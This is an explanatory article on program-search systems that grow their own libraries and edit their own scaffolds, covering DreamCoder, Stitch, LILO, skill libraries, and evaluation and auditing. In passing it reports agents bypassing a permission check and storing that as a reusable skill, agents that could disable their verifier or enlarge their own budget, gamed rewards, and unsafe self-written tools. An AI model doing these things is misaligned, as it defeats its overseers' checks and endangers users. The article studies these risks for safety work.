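# Program-search systems that grow their own libraries and rewrite their own code: risks, guarantees and auditing

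## How a program-search system comes to change itself

In program search, a system generates candidate programs and keeps the ones that pass a test. Some systems also change themselves, by adding new functions to the library from which they build programs or by editing the code of the AI agent that does the searching. Researchers built early versions in the 1980s. Now that language models write usable code, such a system can rewrite its own tools dozens of times in one run, with nobody approving the individual edits.

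Self-modification is a safety problem as well as an engineering one. An edit can remove a safeguard, or raise the system's score without improving the system, and later edits build on the damaged version. Safety therefore depends heavily on what checks each edit before the system keeps it, and on how much of the change an outsider can reconstruct afterwards.

### A search through small programs

In an example from *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016), the task is given as an input-output pair: for the input [-17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11], the program must output [-12, -20, -32, -36, -68]. A program is a chain of operations on lists of whole numbers, each applied to the result of the one before. Four operations are available here: keeping only the negative numbers, multiplying every number by 4, sorting from smallest to largest, and reversing the order. *DeepCoder*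 used a larger set.

The simplest search tries every chain, shortest first, and compares each result with the wanted output. There are 4 chains of one operation, 16 of two, 64 of three and 256 of four. No chain shorter than four operations works, so the search finds "keep the negatives, multiply by 4, sort, reverse" after at most 340 tries. *Narcissus* (2026), a paper on guiding such searches with language models, notes that checking a candidate takes little computation but finding one that passes takes a lot. Balog and colleagues take the running time to be proportional to $C^T$, for $C$ available functions and a program of length $T$. Their language had 34 functions, so the formula gives about 1.3 million candidates at four steps and 45 million at five.

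Better building blocks shorten the search. The search builds programs from a library of basic operations, called primitives, and named functions. Suppose the library gains a fifth function, "sort from largest to smallest". The task above now takes three steps, and the search ends within 155 tries. But for a four-step task that has no use for the new function, the maximum rises from 340 tries to 780.

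The input-output pair serves here as the specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do, but it constrains the program only loosely. A program that also cut its result to the first five numbers would pass, because the example contains five negative numbers, but it would fail on a list with six negative numbers. Every method of accepting a change has some version of this gap between the test and what people meant by it.

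Coding agents also search for programs, but in a much larger space. When an agent repairs a bug by writing a patch, running the project's tests and revising the patch, a language model proposes the candidates and the tests take the place of the input-output pair.

### The library, the scaffold and the weights

A system of this kind could change its library, its scaffold and its model's weights. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the code, prompts and tools around a language model that make it an agent. The weights are the numbers learned in training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In a language-model agent, the library is usually part of the scaffold and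 holds tools and skills that the agent wrote earlier and can call again.

The systems discussed here mostly change the library or the scaffold and keep the language model frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same. One reason is that retraining a large model takes far more computing than editing a few files. Ren and colleagues add that scaffold changes are easier to undo. Some systems, such as the one described in *SIA* (2026), update both the scaffold and the weights.

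A program-search system can change even when its model is frozen. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept one model fixed and let an agent edit seven kinds of scaffold file over ten rounds. The share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Some of that gain is probably specific to those 89 tasks, since the same tasks guided the edits. On a different benchmark of 500 bug repairs, the edited scaffold scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. But the edited scaffold also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of three other model families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, so the benefit of the edits was not limited to the model they were made with.

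*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) hypothesizes that an agent with frozen model weights may still extend the set of changes it can reach by rewriting its scaffold, the code and tools around the model. For example, an agent might write a script for isolating tests, keep it, and then check patches that it had no way of checking before. The paper argues that if quality has a maximum, the gains from repeated revision must add up to no more than the room left, so they shrink toward zero. The frozen weights set that maximum, but if the hypothesis is right, they do not guarantee any particular behavior before the agent reaches it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin specify an experiment that would test the hypothesis by holding the model fixed and varying only the scaffold, but they did not run it.

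### Propose, test, keep, repeat

A self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own library, scaffold or weights. In nearly all self-modifying systems, a change is proposed and tested, the system keeps or discards it, and the next cycle starts from the resulting system.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in general form in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. At round $t$ the system has a persistent state $S_t$. An updater draws a set of candidate changes that depends on that state and on recent experience. The selection step, guided by an evaluator, picks one change $\Delta_t$, and the system commits it, giving $S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t)$. The scheme does not guarantee that $S_{t+1}$ is better or safer than $S_t$. Any guarantee has to come from the selection step, where a rule called the acceptance test decides whether to keep a proposed change.

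The test is useful even if it only checks whether the edited agent works. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) re-analyzed runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, only 49% of the attempted self-edits produced a working agent.

Six acceptance tests cover most of the field:

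- Compression: the system keeps a new library function if it makes the programs found so far shorter to write down, counting the length of the function itself.
- Proof: the system makes a change only after proving, from stated axioms, that the change is useful.
- Benchmark score: the new version attempts a set of tasks, and its score decides.
- Statistical test: the system keeps a change only if the gain is too large or too consistent to put down to luck.
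- Review: a person, or another model, reads the edit and approves or rejects it.
- Certificate: the change arrives with evidence that a small, simple checker can verify.

Self-improving systems have used different tests to decide which changes to keep. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but offered no algorithm for doing it. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as code that it could alter and try out. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the human user, who interpreted the output and pruned bad rules, and so in effect served as the acceptance test. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues had learning programs undo self-modifications that did not speed up long-run reward. Schmidhuber (2003),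 in *Gödel Machines*, later required a proof before any rewrite. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) used compression to grow a library, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with benchmark scores in an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure that writes the proposals editable too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical systems generally rely on statistical estimates and external benchmarks instead of proof.

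### Why change that builds on change is different

A self-changing system can write its own next update, and it can also be used to grade that update. Ordinary software such as a word processor does neither, though it changes often and a bad update can do real harm.

If an agent rewrites its file-reading tool and the new version silently drops the end of long files, the agent makes every later edit to its own code from an incomplete reading of that code. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by this kind of dependence, in which a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one.

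The re-analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence that accumulated edits can help or hurt later ones. In one comparison run, the original, unmodified agent did all the editing. Its share of edits that yielded a working agent fell from 42% in the first half to 23% in the second, as the agents it edited became less like the original. When each agent edited itself, the share rose from 43% to 55%. The analysis found no sign that higher-scoring agents made edits with larger gains.

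Faults can also persist because the system stores them. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same bad workaround, which bypasses a permission check. One agent uses it once and saves nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high task score, and uses it again in later work. A model trained on that work may learn the workaround too.

A change might also weaken the test used to grade later candidates. Most research systems prevent direct changes to the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the code that maintains its archive of earlier versions or chooses which of them to build on, and the main *Hyperagents* experiments kept the evaluation procedure fixed. Lin and colleagues made the verifier and the model settings read-only, because an agent free to edit everything could disable the verifier or give itself a larger reasoning budget. These restrictions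 don't correct flaws the test had from the start. If the test rewards finished tasks and ignores permission violations, it will favor candidates that get around permissions to finish their tasks, in every round.

How faults can build up over long chains of edits is much clearer than how often they do. Gong and colleagues collect many experiments on poisoned memories, gamed rewards and behavior that survives retraining, but they concede that these do not necessarily show risk accumulating under recursive self-improvement.

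### The evaluator and the trusted base

The evaluator is the code and tasks that score a candidate version of the system. Like any software, it has bugs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues needed a score after every round of revision, which the official SWE-bench scorer does not give, so they wrote their own. Before relying on it, they ran it on 50 patches known to be correct, and it wrongly failed 23. They traced the failures to five causes, all in the scorer. A self-modifying agent using that scorer could have discarded good edits and kept others because they suited the scorer's bugs.

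Their scorer was part of the system's trusted base, the computer science term for the parts that must be correct for a system's guarantee to hold. Even in the list example, the trusted base includes the code that runs each chain, the code that compares the result with the wanted output, and the pair itself, since one mistyped number would make the search reject the right program. For a benchmark score, it includes the tasks, the scorer and the isolated environment in which candidates run. For a proof, it includes the proof checker and the axioms about how the hardware and the outside world behave. A small trusted base leaves less to inspect. If the system can edit part of its trusted base, the guarantee lasts only until the first bad edit to that part.

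### What makes such a system auditable

A self-modifying system is auditable if an outsider can determine, for each change it has kept, what changed, why the system accepted it, and what the system can now do.

What changed is the easiest question to answer, provided somebody kept records. The basic record is the diff, which lists the lines an edit removed from the code and the lines it added. Lin and colleagues store each edit as one entry in a version-control history, so an auditor can read or reverse it separately. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) goes further and proposes a design in which an agent's rules are part of its log, so every self-modification is logged and an auditor can replay a run as it stood before the change. The paper warns that self-modification is invisible and irreversible without some such record, but it does not build or measure a self-improving agent on the design.

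To understand why the system accepted a change, an auditor needs the diff, the acceptance test as it stood at the time, the results, and preferably the reason for the proposal. The scaffold-editing agent of Lin and colleagues must attach a note to every edit, giving the evidence of failure, the presumed cause, the fix, the tasks it should repair and the tasks it might break. The next round of tests checks the prediction, and the system reverts edits that fail. A prediction tested this way is much better than a plausible explanation written afterwards.

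After a system changes itself, it is hard to tell what it can now do. A one-line diff can give an agent network access or let it save scripts for later use, so the size of a diff is no guide to its consequences. Lin and colleagues found that their agent reliably predicted what an edit would fix but failed to predict what it would break. It helps to test the new version on tasks that played no part in choosing the edit, and to re-run everything the old version could do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also suggest giving the system many tries at each task in a fixed set, before and after the change, and recording the share of tasks it solves at least once. That share is a rough lower bound on what the system can do, and it depends on which tasks are included.

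According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test models inside strong scaffolds, but largely schedule new assessments around training events, such as a finished training run or a jump in computing power. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold between two assessments without either event occurring.

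## Library learning: how solved programs become new building blocks

Every function that a task does not need slows the search, so experts have usually designed a separate library by hand for each kind of problem. In library learning, the system does part of this work. It solves the easier problems with the operations it has, looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and stores the best of them as new functions, called abstractions.

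DreamCoder, which uses compression as its acceptance test, is the usual point of comparison for later work.

### DreamCoder's three phases

DreamCoder starts from a small base language and a set of training tasks, typically 100 to 200. The tasks have to be related and range from easy to hard, because the system solves the hard ones using functions it learned from the easy ones. It then repeats a cycle of three phases.

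In the waking phase, the system draws a random batch of tasks and searches for a program that solves each one. A neural network called the recognition model takes a task's examples and predicts which library functions the solution will use. The search tries programs in order of predicted probability until its time runs out. For each task, the system keeps up to five working programs, giving priority to those that are short when written with the current library.

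In the abstraction phase, the system rewrites the stored programs in many equivalent ways and collects the parts they share as candidate functions. It adds to the library the candidate that most improves a score, and repeats this until no addition raises the score.

The dreaming phase trains the recognition model. Since 100 to 200 tasks are too few to train a neural network, the system makes up more. It assembles random programs from the library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks. It then searches for the most probable program that solves each invented task, which may differ from the program that produced it. The network is trained to predict that solution. Half the training examples come from invented tasks and half from real tasks the system has solved.

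The system always trains the network on one preferred solution, which teaches it not to spend time on different ways of writing the same program. In a small test on sums, Ellis and colleagues found unnecessary additions of zero in 2.5% of the programs sampled from a network trained this way, compared with 31.9% for the older training method.

The phases complement each other because new functions shorten programs and the network reduces the number of plausible choices at each step. If a solution needs six steps and the library has 20 functions, there are $20^6$, or 64 million, candidates. If two new functions cut the solution to four steps, the number falls to $22^4$, about 234,000. If the network then narrows each choice to five likely functions, $5^4$, or 625, candidates remain.

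### What a new function costs and saves

Suppose the same fragment of 8 symbols occurs in $n$ places in the stored solutions. Putting it in the library adds 8 symbols, and replacing each copy with a one-symbol name saves 7, so the net saving is $7n - 8$ symbols. A fragment used four times saves 20 symbols, while one used only once adds 1. This formula leaves out arguments, the values that a caller passes to a function. Most useful functions take arguments, and each call has to write them out, which reduces the saving.

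DreamCoder's actual score uses probabilities in place of symbol counts. For a library $D$, it is

$$\log P[D] + \max_{\theta}\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \log \sum_{\rho \in B_x} P[x \mid \rho] \max_{\rho' \to^* \rho} P[\rho' \mid D, \theta] + \log P[\theta \mid D] - |\theta|_0\Big)$$

The first term penalizes larger libraries. Ellis and colleagues set $P[D]$ proportional to $\exp(-\lambda \sum_{\rho \in D} \text{size}(\rho))$, so $\log P[D]$ falls by $\lambda$ for every symbol in a library function. The designers choose $\lambda$, which controls how readily the library grows. If library symbols counted four times as much as program symbols in the example above, the penalty for the function would be 32, and using it four times would give a net loss of 4 instead of a net gain of 20.

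The sum over $x$ measures how well the library expresses the solutions. $X$ is the set of tasks, $x$ is one task, and $B_x$ is the set of up to five programs stored for it. $P[x \mid \rho]$ is the probability that program $\rho$ produces the task's data. For tasks given by input-output pairs, it is 1 if the program gets them right and 0 otherwise. $\theta$ gives each library function a weight that sets how likely it is to appear in a program. $P[\rho' \mid D, \theta]$ is the probability of getting $\rho'$ by drawing functions at random with those weights. Each extra symbol multiplies this probability by a factor of at most one, so long programs get low scores.

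The notation $\rho' \to^* \rho$ means that $\rho'$ becomes $\rho$ once its function calls are carried out. The inner maximum therefore lets the system rewrite each stored program in the equivalent form that best suits the new library. In the last two terms, $P[\theta \mid D]$ is a prior on the weights, and $|\theta|_0$ is the number of weights, which adds a small penalty for every function.

### Refactoring, version spaces and e-graphs

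Without the rewriting step, DreamCoder would miss its best functions. Two of its tasks are to double every number in a list and to subtract one from every number. In a base language with nothing but recursion, both solutions are loops that take the first element of a list $l$, do some arithmetic on it and continue with the rest. The loops differ only in the arithmetic, which is "first element of $l$ plus first element of $l$" in one and "first element of $l$ minus 1" in the other. Both expressions use $l$, a variable that exists only inside the loop, so a caller outside the loop cannot pass them in as arguments.

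The solution is to rewrite the arithmetic as a small function applied to the first element, "$z \mapsto z + z$" in one program and "$z \mapsto z - 1$" in the other. These functions don't mention $l$, so a caller can pass them in. Both programs then share the same loop, which applies a given function to each element of a list. Programmers call this *map*, and it is useful in many programs.

Refactoring means rewriting a program without changing what it does. Ellis and colleagues count about $10^{14}$ possible refactorings for each of these two short programs. Even the sum $5 + 5$ has several, because each 5 can stay or become a variable $x$ set to 5. This gives $x + x$, $x + 5$, $5 + x$ and $5 + 5$, but only $x + x$ leads to a general function for doubling.

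DreamCoder stores such alternatives in a version space, a data structure that keeps one copy of the parts they share and marks where they differ. All four forms fit in a single expression, $\{5, x\} + \{5, x\}$, with two choice points. An expression with twenty such points would represent about a million programs in roughly the space of one.

DreamCoder combines this with ideas from e-graphs, which are graphs that record which pieces of code are equivalent. Take $(1 + 1) \times (5 + 5)$. One step of refactoring turns $1 + 1$ into double(1), or $5 + 5$ into double(5), but not both. The graph records the two equivalences separately, so the system can combine them to get double(1) × double(5) without searching two steps deep. With these methods, a graph of a million nodes, built in minutes, represents all $10^{14}$ refactorings of the list programs. The computation required still grows exponentially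 with the number of refactoring steps, and Ellis and colleagues normally stop at three.

There is a proof that a single refactoring step, as defined mathematically, produces every valid rewrite and no invalid ones. A bug in the code that carries out the step could still change what a solution does, unless each rewritten program is checked against the original.

### What DreamCoder solved and what it learned

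Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains: list processing, text editing, drawing, building towers from blocks, describing text patterns, fitting curves, physical laws, and basic recursive programming. In text editing, with a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 competition problems before learning and 79.6% after. Its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's rules, which allowed an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%. The best competitor had solved 82.4%, using a library hand-written for each problem.

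DreamCoder solved nearly 100% of held-out drawing and tower problems, but at most 60% with either the ability to add functions or the recognition model removed. Better refactoring helped only a little on the 60 physical laws, where DreamCoder averaged 84.3% and an earlier system with a weaker refactoring method averaged 81.1%. It mattered more for recursive programming. Starting from a few operations of the 1959 language Lisp, DreamCoder solved all 20 exercises with a library of 11 functions, while the earlier system built 14 less general functions and failed on the harder exercises. DreamCoder's run took about five days on 64 processors.

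Many of the learned functions would be familiar to a programmer. In list processing, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, then used that to find the $n$th largest, and then sorted lists by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls. With only the starting operations, the same program would make 32, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than $10^{72}$ years to find that version. The drawing library included routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and the physics library included vector sums and an inverse-square pattern that fits both gravity and electric force. Other routines were harder to interpret, such as one that draws an S-shaped curve.

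The preference for short programs can also make learned patterns too general. From strings such as -00:16:05.9 and -00:33:24.7, the system inferred a text pattern that can also generate -00:93:53.2. If these are times, the minutes cannot be 93. "Any two digits" is a shorter rule than "00 to 59", and the examples did not rule it out.

### Stitch and babble: faster ways to find shared code

DreamCoder's method becomes very slow on long programs. Two tools from 2022 keep the compression objective but find the functions differently.

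*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) describes Stitch, which skips most of the refactoring and builds candidate functions directly. Stitch starts with an empty pattern that matches everything and fills it in piece by piece, for example from "3 + something" to "3 + (something × something)". Filling in a pattern can only reduce the number of places where it matches, and no function can save more at a place than the length of the code there. The total length of the code at all the matching places is therefore an upper limit on what any completed version of the pattern could save. Suppose Stitch has already found a function with a net gain of 20, and a partial pattern matches three fragments of 6 symbols. That pattern can save at most 18, so Stitch drops it and everything that could grow from it. The method is guaranteed to find the best single function,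 except in a rare case that Bowers and colleagues describe but never saw affect the result.

On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step and used less than a hundredth of the memory. It usually compressed the programs as well as DreamCoder did, or better. On eight larger collections of 250 programs each, Stitch's average run time ranged from a quarter of a second to 77 seconds, while DreamCoder found no functions after running for hours with 256 gigabytes of memory.

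Stitch compares programs as written, so it cannot detect that $2 \times 8$ and $7 \times 2$ are both doublings, and it does poorly at learning functions like *map*. Bowers and colleagues show that a little refactoring helps considerably. Their prototype, which ran one refactoring step before the search and ranked the results by DreamCoder's score, learned all five of the list functions they tested in 51 minutes. DreamCoder needed four refactoring steps and more than two and a half days.

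The other tool, *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022), instead lets the user supply equations that hold in the domain, such as $X + Y = Y + X$. It uses them to find programs that mean the same thing but look different, and stores all the variants in an e-graph. It then applies anti-unification, which compares pairs of expressions, keeps what they share and puts a variable wherever they differ. For example, $2 + 1$ and $3 + 1$ give $X + 1$. With the equation above, babble finds the same pattern in $2 + 1$ and $1 + 3$.

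An example in the babble paper shows how sensitive compression is to the way programs happen to be written. Three drawing programs, with 208 symbols in total, contain some pointless instructions to scale a shape by a factor of 1. A method that only compares text finds a good function for scaled polygons, which shrinks the collection to 72 symbols. If the pointless instructions are deleted first, the collection starts at 196 symbols, but the same method finds a worse function and ends at 81, because the "scale by 1" instructions had made the shapes look alike. babble reaches 72 even without those instructions when it is given the equation that any shape equals itself scaled by 1.

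babble was 10 to 100 times faster than DreamCoder and compressed better. On a collection of 250 gadget drawings, it reduced 35,713 symbols to 6,798 without equations and to 5,037 with them. The equations come from human experts, however, and they join the trusted base. If someone supplied $X / X = 1$, which fails when $X$ is zero, babble could treat two programs as equivalent that behave differently.

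### LILO: naming what compression finds

Language models changed how these systems search for solutions more than how they search for library functions. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) keeps Stitch for compression but uses Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to propose many of the solutions. It then runs a conventional search for programs the model missed. LILO also rebuilds its whole library from the base language in every round, so a poor function learned early can drop out later.

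Giving the model Stitch's functions made it worse at solving tasks. Stitch gives its functions numbered names, such as fn_42, and Grand and colleagues suspected that rewriting the examples with these names had made the examples harder to understand. So they added a step called AutoDoc, in which a language model reads each function's code and some examples of its use, then writes a name and a short description. For instance, fn_42 matched any of the letters a, e, i, o and u, and the model named it vowel_regex. Later names could build on earlier ones.

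The table gives the average share of test tasks solved over three runs.

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Model with numbered functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Model with named, documented functions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| Model and conventional search, no library | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
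| LILO: model, conventional search and documented functions | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Documentation recovered part of the loss in text editing, most of it in scene questions and none in drawing. Even with names, the model did worse than it had with no library. The full system did best in every domain, but its lead over the same search without a library was half a point or less in two domains. In drawing the lead was 11 points, but the standard deviation of LILO's results across runs was 22 points. These results may not hold for current models, which are much better at reading unfamiliar code.

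The benefit of the libraries is much clearer for conventional search. Grand and colleagues gave each final library to a search with a fixed time limit and no language model. The search solved 0.9% of drawing tasks with the base language, 30.6% with DreamCoder's library and 41.1% with LILO's. On text editing tasks, it solved 22.0%, 41.6% and 64.3%, respectively.

The documentation also contained mistakes. Two functions that draw polygons got names that describe the repeated moving and turning but don't indicate that the result is a polygon. The model correctly described one function as increasing an angle at each step, but then reused the idea in descriptions of later functions, where it was unclear or wrong. LILO doesn't check the descriptions against the code, and the model reads them when it solves the next tasks, so an error can also affect the search.

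### Library learning in 2025 and 2026

DreamCoder, Stitch and LILO were still standard reference points in 2026, and researchers have extended the approach to mathematical proof. *VeriBase* (2026) describes how to build libraries of theorems for software verification, so that a project can reuse both code and the facts proved about it. It cites DreamProver, which adapts the waking and sleeping phases to theorem proving and turns intermediate results into a library for later proofs. A proof checker can establish that a stored theorem is true, whereas compression cannot establish that an ordinary function is correct. Whether the theorem is worth storing still depends on how much it is reused.

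Compression uses only tasks already solved, so it poorly suits a learner that has to choose its functions before it knows what comes next. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how a learner builds a library step by step while uncertain about future tasks. Scaling to real-world programs is also still difficult. Bowers and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that even their larger programs were far smaller than real codebases, and Grand and colleagues left extending LILO to everyday languages such as Python as future work. Language-model agents that save their own skills have mostly relied on rules of thumb to decide what to keep.

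### What compression selects for

One advantage of compression as an acceptance test is that an outsider can check it. Given the stored solutions, the library and the length assigned to each symbol, an auditor can recompute how much compression a function provided. The auditor can also expand the function into basic operations to see exactly what it does. Confirming that no better candidate existed is harder, but it matters less for safety.

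If the refactoring is correct, the old solutions still behave as they did and take less space. Compression doesn't guarantee that the library will help with new tasks, but the evidence is good when those tasks resemble the old ones. Bowers and colleagues trained Stitch on 80% of each large collection and measured compression on the remaining 20%. The gap was widest for bridge-building programs, where the compression ratio fell from 4.36 on the training programs to 3.78 on the others. The ratio barely changed in the other seven collections. But both groups were random samples from the same collection, so the test does not cover different kinds of task. Stitch and DreamCoder also discard functions that help with only one task, even if they would save space overall.

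The sum contains no term for safety. Suppose four stored programs delete a file using the same 8 symbols, and one of them first uses 2 symbols to ask the user for permission. Because the deletion code occurs four times, adding it to the library as a function saves a net 20 symbols. The version that asks first occurs only once, so storing it would save 9 symbols but add 10, and it stays out. The old programs behave as before, including the one that asks. But later searches can now delete a file with one symbol, while deleting with permission takes three. If the examples for a new task do not check whether the program asked, the search will favor the version that does not. DreamCoder's own programs do nothing this dangerous, since they draw pictures and edit lists, but the same objective would have this bias in an agent with access to real files.

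Compression does not measure clarity either, although shorter programs are often easier to read. Cao and colleagues thought babble's functions made intuitive sense but left readability to future user studies. Names help readers but can also mislead them. One of LILO's functions is named for replacing a consonant, but its code looks for any character that is not a vowel. The two are equivalent on lowercase words, but the code would also replace a digit or a hyphen, which an auditor who read only the name would miss.

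## Faults that spread through a growing library

A program that calls a library function also inherits the function's mistakes. DreamCoder's sorting program, for example, depends on a library function that finds the largest element. Suppose that function started comparing from zero, so it returned 0 for a list of negative numbers. If no stored task contained such a list, the function could still pass the compression test, and the functions built on it would fail on such lists too. The search would also favor the faulty function in new programs, because one call is shorter than the correct code written out.

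Changing an early function can also break later programs that depend on it. Suppose the function returns 0 for an empty list, and a later program uses that 0 to detect empty lists. If somebody changes the function to stop with an error instead, the program breaks although nobody edited it. The diff shows only the changed function, not the programs that call it.

### When a larger library slows the search

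Even a correct function enlarges the search space for programs of a given length. In the earlier case, a library of 20 functions and a six-step program gave 64 million candidates. Doubling the library to 40 shrinks the search if the new functions shorten programs to four steps, since $40^4$ is only 2.56 million. If programs shrink only to five steps, there are $40^5$, or 102.4 million, candidates, 60% more than before. A task that doesn't use the new functions still takes six steps, and its search space grows 64-fold, to about 4.1 billion.

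In general, growing a library from $N$ to $N'$ functions pays only if the program length falls from $T$ to a $T'$ that satisfies

$$\frac{T'}{T} < \frac{\log N}{\log N'}.$$

If a library grows from 20 to 40 functions, programs must become about 19% shorter for the search to stay as fast. If the new functions save only one step out of six, the library can grow from 20 to 36 functions before the search becomes slower.

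Near-duplicates add choices without making programs shorter. If the 20 new functions were slightly different copies of the old ones, every task would require 64 times as much search. Stale entries, which were once correct but no longer fit their surroundings, add to the search in the same way. The system may also choose them by mistake, because an outdated function often still runs and returns a plausible answer.

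### From functions to skills

Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is the usual early example of a language model that builds its own library. It writes code for a task, runs the code in the game, and stores what works under a description in plain language. The check covers only the task at hand, so it doesn't show whether the stored code will hurt performance on other tasks.

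Later agents store skills, which are often folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and configuration files. *VCE-Skill* (2026) describes a format in which an agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and loads the instructions when it activates the skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveyed 124 papers on such libraries, of which two are from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

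Frequent reuse makes a library more valuable, but it also gives a faulty entry more chances to do damage. Early systems reused their entries less than newer models do. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems whose reported results in mathematics had improved after they learned a library. The systems almost never reused the functions, and the gains came mainly from correcting errors and comparing several attempts. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a compact library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o accumulated narrow skills and used them less.

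Skills that models write for themselves have a mixed record. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Library Drift* that human-written skills raised success on the SkillsBench benchmark by 16.2 percentage points, while model-written skills gave no improvement. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites a loss of 1.3 points for model-written skills.

*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 166 tasks, grouped in families of eight or nine, and let each model revise its skills after every task. Six models scored higher than they did without skills, one scored the same and four scored lower. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 8.4 points, and wrote about one skill per family. GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6.0 points even though it used stored skills on 85% of tasks, so frequent use does not show that a library helps.

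### Unsafe tools that agents write and reuse

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents write unsafe tools and then reuse them. They built 25 cases, each with two similar tasks in a row. In one case, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive file into a folder, and may save a tool for doing so. It then gets another archive, which might contain a file whose path leads out of the folder and into the system's own files, where an unsafe tool would write it.

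An AI judge rated the agent's conduct in the second task unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average across eight language models, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. The main results don't compare these agents with ones that did the second task without a saved tool, so it is unclear how much of the unsafe conduct came from reusing tools. The models are at least a year old.

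A tool that works correctly for one task can become unsafe when it is reused for another. In one of the team's examples, an agent wrote a tool that finds personal details in customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. It later used the same tool on medical records, where it missed ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Testing the tool on customer records would not have revealed the problem.

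### Faulty skills as material for new ones

A text skill can pass on a fault even if no later skill calls it, because the model reads its existing skills while writing new ones. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Over five rounds, an agent attempted the tasks and wrote skills from its own work. One version kept every skill, and another kept only skills that passed a series of checks. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

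| Round | Skills kept without checks | Tasks solved | Skills kept with checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the unchecked library. Deleting eight harmful skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round 3. Deleting those skills and everything the model had written while it could see them recovered 6.7 points. In one example, a skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code led to two later skills on related operations. After the team deleted only the original, the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

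The evidence for a peak and decline is weak. The drop from 62% to 50% is about six tasks, and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. A single run of each version does little to support Shang and colleagues' argument that chance could not produce such different trends. On a separate set of 200 simpler tasks, the unchecked library still scored higher than the hand-written skills (65.5% against 57.5%), and the checked library scored 69.0%.

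Whether a fault outlives its source may depend on the model. *EVOMAL* (2026) studied deliberately infected skills. After the original infected skill was gone, the infection kept spreading in one model's library, while two other models no longer retrieved the skills they had written for specific tasks. Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) demonstrated that faults can also enter an agent's own scaffold through its benchmark.

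### How often agents notice a bad entry

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, checked 575 skills for internal contradictions, such as instructions that describe something the script does not do. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. They then built 49 tasks whose most direct solution ran into a known contradiction, and tested three models on them with no skill, the original skill, or a repaired one.

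The models opened the faulty skill in 97% of the runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it followed the fault in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. DeepSeek encountered the fault and still passed the relevant checks in 56% of runs, compared with 27% for Haiku and 22% for Qwen. The faulty skills were still much better than none. Haiku's average score was 0.53 without a skill, 0.74 with the faulty one and 0.88 with the repaired one.

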